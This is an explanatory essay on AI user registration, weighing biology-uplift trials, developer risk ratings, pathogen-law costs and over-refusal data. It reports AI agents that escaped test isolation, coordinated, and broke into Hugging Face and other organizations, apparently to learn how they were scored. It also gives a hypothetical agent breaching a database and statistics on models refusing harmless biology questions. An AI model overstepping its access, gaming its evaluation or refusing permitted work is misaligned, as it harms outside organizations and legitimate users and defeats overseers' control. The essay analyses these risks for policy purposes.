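In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. OpenAI found that they were probably agents it had been testing for hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test was scoring them. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during misconfigured tests.

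Customer registration wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI knew who was running the test, and testing a model for dangerous abilities is a legitimate purpose. The attack happened because containment failed, and the rules for AI customers don't address containment.

The select agent program regulates the laboratory that holds a pathogen as well as the people who use it. A comparable license for AI developers could require them to isolate dangerous tests from the internet, let outsiders inspect the arrangements, give someone the power to stop a test immediately, and report any escape. These conditions would apply even to a developer with no customers.

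A registered customer's AI agent can also do harm that the customer didn't intend. Suppose a small company tells an agent to find the cheapest laboratory supplies, and the agent breaks into a seller's database to compare prices. The register would identify the company, but it wouldn't show whether anyone there had intended the break-in. Similarly, a car's registration leads the police to the owner, who may not have been driving.

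McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue*, calls this a gap between identity and authority. Organizations that set standards for identifying companies and signing in to accounts, including GLEIF and FIDO, are working on ways to prove that a human approved an agent's action.

A DNA supplier or a cloud laboratory could refuse any order that came without such proof. But this would not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents that broke in never asked for permission. Approval systems protect only the businesses that agents deal with openly, so containment is needed to protect the others.

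Registration would therefore have to require people who use agents to limit what an agent can reach, keep records of what it does, stop it when something goes wrong, and report serious incidents. A regulator could enforce these duties without proving that the user intended the harm.

But the user shouldn't carry all the responsibility. A user who gives an agent unnecessary passwords has made an avoidable mistake, but if the agent ignores a clear instruction to stay out of other people's systems, the developer is much better able to find and fix the cause. If a law on agents put all the responsibility on the account holder, as OpenAI's cybersecurity contract does, developers would have less reason to prevent the failures that only they can correct.

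## Is the danger large enough to justify the cost to legitimate users?

Registration takes time, money and privacy from honest people, so it has to prevent enough harm to be worth it. In the largest laboratory trial so far, AI models from mid-2025 gave novices modest help at most. Developers believe their 2026 models could help skilled teams much more, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence. The burden on users is somewhat easier to measure, because American scientists have worked under strict pathogen rules for more than 20 years.

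### What novices achieved in a laboratory

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people an AI model, give others only the internet, and see who can do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this kind with 153 people in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques.

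The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks modeled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to choose. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

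The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). That difference of one person means very little, since the results are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Other results lean slightly in AI's favor. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could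 therefore plausibly have hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success.

Even if the 1.4-fold uplift is real, the danger it adds depends on how likely a novice was to succeed without AI, how many people try, and how much harm one success would do. If a novice had a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing a harmful project, AI would raise it to 1.4 in 1,000.

Participants' experiences during the study help explain the small effect. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and people who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

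### What the trial leaves open

The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference between the groups at the success rates observed. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent would require roughly 300 people in each group.

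The trial also can't measure what newer models do. The most recent model participants could use, Claude Opus 4.1, became available four days before the trial ended. And the trial doesn't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials from suppliers, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. Their success rates therefore probably overstate what a novice could do alone, with or without AI.

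AI helped novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them.

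The figures of 4.16 and 1.4 measure different things, so averaging them would not be meaningful. Together they suggest that in 2025 AI was much better at supplying biological knowledge than at helping beginners use it in a laboratory. Someone who already has the manual technique might therefore benefit more than either group of novices in the laboratory trial.

### What developers believe about their 2026 models

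No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so the main evidence on these models comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic uses two danger levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new weapon.

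In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model and judged that it did not reach CB-2. The company called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at the same level, again with some uncertainty.

Anthropic is less sure about beginners than the CB-1 label might suggest. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the company finds it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* gives a second-hand report of a tabletop study, in which teams plan a project without carrying it out. It says that generalist biologists using the model outperformed teams of specialists. If accurate, this suggests that the model greatly helps people with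 some training, but a good plan can still fail in the laboratory.

Outside review is valuable because a company has reasons both to exaggerate these dangers, which make its product sound powerful, and to play them down, since a higher rating could require expensive safeguards. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points to Anthropic's dependence on tests that need a lot of human labor. The newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR knew of dated from May, two Mythos releases earlier. Slow human tests may struggle to keep up with models released every few months.

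The evidence of danger is stronger in cybersecurity, because a model can act on a computer system without anyone needing laboratory skill. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits, but only modestly higher than Mythos Preview. OpenAI is evidently worried about GPT-6 Astra too, since it keeps the model's standard cyber safeguards on even for most individual users it has verified. These are the companies' own judgments, but the July break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can attack a real organization.

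### What the pathogen laws cost researchers

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) provide the best evidence on how registration burdens scientists, in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*. They studied published research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after the two laws that created most of the select agent rules. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the laws don't cover.

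The field grew. Researchers published more papers each year, and more organizations worked together. Dias and colleagues had expected a few approved institutions to become gatekeepers, but that didn't happen. However, each paper cost far more. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives the figures:

| Subject of research | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
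|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Unregulated research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, so something other than the laws was raising costs. Dividing the anthrax and Ebola increases by the *Klebsiella* increase leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

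Even these adjusted figures probably overstate the effect of the laws. Government funding for the two pathogens surged after the anthrax letters, and it often takes time for a sudden increase in funding to produce papers. Morse adds that the study didn't account for changes in the type of research, such as more animal experiments in expensive high-containment laboratories. He worked at the CDC, which enforces the rules, and helped design the original framework, so he had some reason to defend it. His objection is still sound, because a comparison with one ordinary bacterium can't separate the effect of regulation from that of a shift to more ambitious experiments.

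The findings on people and collaboration are mixed. Authors left select agent research faster than before, but the *Klebsiella* researchers showed no such change. American scientists wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues but fewer papers on one kind of anthrax research. That research didn't involve live, virulent bacteria, so the strictest rules on handling them can't directly explain the decline. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, said the laws had inhibited international collaboration more generally. Her claim goes further than the published results.

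Interviews give a better idea of where the time went. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, told Grant that she waited about a month for clearance to enter a top-containment laboratory in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months to enter even the next level down, partly because the Army had added its own checks. She also spent nine months trying to get a sample from Germany of the virus that had killed an American soldier.

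Yet researchers objected to the paperwork more than to the background checks. Casman's interviewees complained about duties such as recording the exact volume of a sample whenever they moved it between containers. In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that select agents should be regulated, and respondents considered the FBI's security risk assessment the most effective part of the system. The survey may have missed some of the strongest opponents, since scientists who gave up select agent work had less reason to answer.

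AI developers could avoid that burden because their computers can log each request automatically. Delays and restrictions on foreign partners are more likely to carry over to AI.

### What refusals cost

Models that don't require registration can also burden legitimate users, because a cautious model may refuse an honest question. *BioTIER* put its harmless questions to 52 models, and most answered more than 98 percent of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, at 76.3 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7 percent.

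These figures probably understate how useful Claude was for ordinary biology. The refusals clustered around questions close to a dangerous topic, and the benchmark deliberately includes many of those. A student asking how cells divide would rarely meet a refusal, but virologists and biosafety officers, who most need the answers, would meet them much more often.

*BioTIER* also found that stricter safeguards don't always burden legitimate users much. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5 percent of the dangerous questions in May 2026 and 73.5 percent in July, while its answers to harmless ones hardly changed. But the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 95 percent of the dangerous questions, although *BioTIER* didn't test whether its answers were accurate.

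Nobody has measured how much research these refusals delay. *BioTIER* counts refused questions rather than failed projects, and a refused scientist may still get the answer by rephrasing the question or asking a colleague. The benchmark's results also predate tests of Claude Fable 5. When that model launched, the blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a sometimes comically broad range of biology questions sent users to a weaker model. Anthropic says it has since greatly reduced these interruptions.

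Registration could reduce the burden on verified scientists, but only if approval is quick. If approval takes months, many will use models that don't require registration.

### Who would bear the burden

The same form is a much greater burden for a small firm than for a large university. The university has a compliance office and can spread the work over hundreds of researchers, while a three-person company has to pull a scientist out of the laboratory. Independent researchers also need to find a sponsor. Rivera warns that the developers of biological tools aren't well equipped to decide which customers to trust, and that their decisions could make access to science more unequal.

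Researchers with money can often get around a restriction by generating their own private data or rebuilding a tool they aren't allowed to modify. Rivera cites OpenFold, an open version of AlphaFold 2, as an example of this duplicated effort. Laboratories with less money have to do without the restricted data or tool. Hosted access also hinders both groups, because scientists usually need a model's weights to adapt it to their own problem.

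Institutions in poorer countries could have the most trouble proving that they are legitimate. A good public health laboratory may have no formal biosafety committee, and a foreign reviewer may not recognize its name or be able to check its registration online. Regional universities or health agencies could vouch for such laboratories if AI companies accepted their word.

Foreign nationals may lose access because of their citizenship alone, as they can under the select agent law and did under the June 2026 export controls.

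Some of the delayed users would be working on defenses. According to Morse, the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman argued that pathogen rules could leave society more vulnerable by hindering research on countermeasures. A hospital could likewise become more vulnerable if its security team waited weeks for a model that attackers already had. An emergency route for defensive work would help, provided reviewers prepared it in advance.

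### Privacy and the power to exclude

A registration system links a person's legal identity to what they ask, which might reveal an illness or a political opinion. If someone steals a scan of a user's passport, the user can't replace their face or date of birth the way they could replace a stolen password.

A separate company could check the user's identity document, tell the AI developer only that the person passed, and delete the scan. A breach at the developer would then expose less personal data. But if nobody keeps an identifying record, a banned user can return under a new account. To prevent this, the verifier could keep a protected code derived from the document, which would let it recognize the same document later without storing the scan.

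Time limits on stored conversations involve a similar compromise. Fable 5 users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, according to thezvi. Deleting conversations after that limits how much a thief could take, but it also prevents reviewers from using them to notice a project that develops over several months. A company could keep serious warnings longer than ordinary conversations, and let users see and challenge any warnings about themselves.

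The power to refuse access can also serve a company's commercial interests. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that Anthropic restricts Fable's help with developing frontier models, as well as with biology and hacking. Anthropic initially planned to alter such requests without telling the user in a narrow set of cases. After strong criticism, it changed the policy within 48 hours, and users now see when a weaker model takes over.

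A company may have legitimate reasons not to help its competitors, but it should state commercial restrictions separately from safety rules, so that a rival can't lose access to a biology tool because of a business dispute. Users should also always know when a restriction has affected an answer, since a researcher who unknowingly gets worse results could publish a mistake.

Critics may need a company's permission to test its model, so the company could withdraw access from someone who had published an embarrassing flaw and call the decision a safety measure. Requiring written reasons and allowing appeals to a neutral body, like the one Bloomfield and colleagues propose for restricted data, would make this harder. Governments that control access need similar limits.

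### The case for broad registration

The best argument for broad registration is that a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe can justify a large inconvenience. A rule is worth its cost if

d × H > C

where d is the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, H is the harm it would cause, and C is the total cost of the rule. Suppose 100 million people each spend ten minutes registering. That is nearly 17 million hours, or about $500 million at $30 an hour. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the rule only has to reduce its probability by 1 in 20,000.

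Those figures are invented, and they leave out privacy, wrongful refusals and the cost of running the system. But they show why someone could accept the laboratory trial's results and still want everyone to register. Broad registration also removes the need to predict which ability will prove dangerous. The Center for AI Safety's *Biosecurity and AI* makes a related case for limiting access to a wide range of biological AI models and laboratory equipment, with customer checks and monitoring of users' behavior. It acknowledges that some restrictions will involve tradeoffs with legitimate research.

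However, the reduction in risk might be close to zero, because an attacker can use an open-weight model or register under their real name, as an honest user would. The calculation also leaves out alternatives. Governments might prevent more harm by spending the same $500 million on DNA screening or vaccines.

### The case for checking only a few capabilities

Narrow registration, which checks only people who want restricted capabilities, fits the present evidence on users better than broad registration does. If mid-2025 models gave novices little practical help, and 2026 models mainly help people who already have skills, most users of an ordinary chatbot pose almost no additional danger. Narrow registration would also put far fewer honest people under suspicion.

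The attackers Anthropic worries about most are well-resourced, so they are the best able to pass a legitimacy check. Narrow registration would be more effective against a capable individual without an institution. Its effectiveness also depends on companies restricting the right capabilities.

### The case for controlling materials instead

Some researchers would leave most models open and concentrate controls on DNA, equipment and pathogens, because an attacker needs physical materials as well as a computer file. Scientists could still inspect and adapt models, and the controls would work against attackers whatever model they used. Physical controls also have plenty of room for improvement. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* describes how the think tank had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to its coworking space without being asked any questions. A short fragment is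 far from a virus, but the supplier could easily have asked about the customer.

IFP believes securing the DNA supply could substantially reduce biological risks from AI. Rivera would also strengthen screening before restricting today's biological tools, but considers screening only one layer of protection.

Materials controls also have gaps. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that list-based screening is uneven and will probably miss AI-generated agents over time. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, the select agent rules focus on whole genomes and so leave out many smaller sequences of concern. Morse notes that people with some microbiological training can isolate many select agents from nature. Materials controls also offer no protection against cyberattacks, which require no DNA or laboratory.

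Many proposals combine the positions. Harvard's Belfer Center, for example, recommends verifying customers and screening all synthetic DNA and RNA orders longer than 50 nucleotides, including private ones. It also recommends that licensed auditors enforce biosecurity safeguards on frontier models.

### What the three sides disagree about

Much of the dispute is about what now stops people from causing a biological catastrophe. If the main obstacle is expert knowledge, a model that supplies it could be dangerous, and checking the model's users makes sense. If the main obstacle is manual skill or access to materials, controls on laboratories and suppliers should reduce the risk more than checks on model users. Supporters of narrow registration expect knowledge to be the obstacle in a few kinds of work, while supporters of broad registration doubt that anyone can identify those kinds in advance.

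A restricted model also has to be compared with what an attacker could get without it. It might be far more useful to an attacker than an internet search but only slightly more useful than a free open-weight model. In that case, the danger from AI would be real, but requiring registration for the restricted model would barely reduce it.

A better trial could test both points by comparing groups that use the internet alone, the best open-weight model or a restricted model, and by including trained biologists as well as novices. If the restricted model helped much more than the open one, the case for registration would be stronger. If all three groups failed at the same manual steps, governments would have a good reason to spend more on controlling materials.

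Such trials are expensive and slow, and ethics rules limit what participants may make. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the work ended, and developers had released newer models by then. Governments will probably have to decide on access rules before anyone has tested the models those rules would cover.
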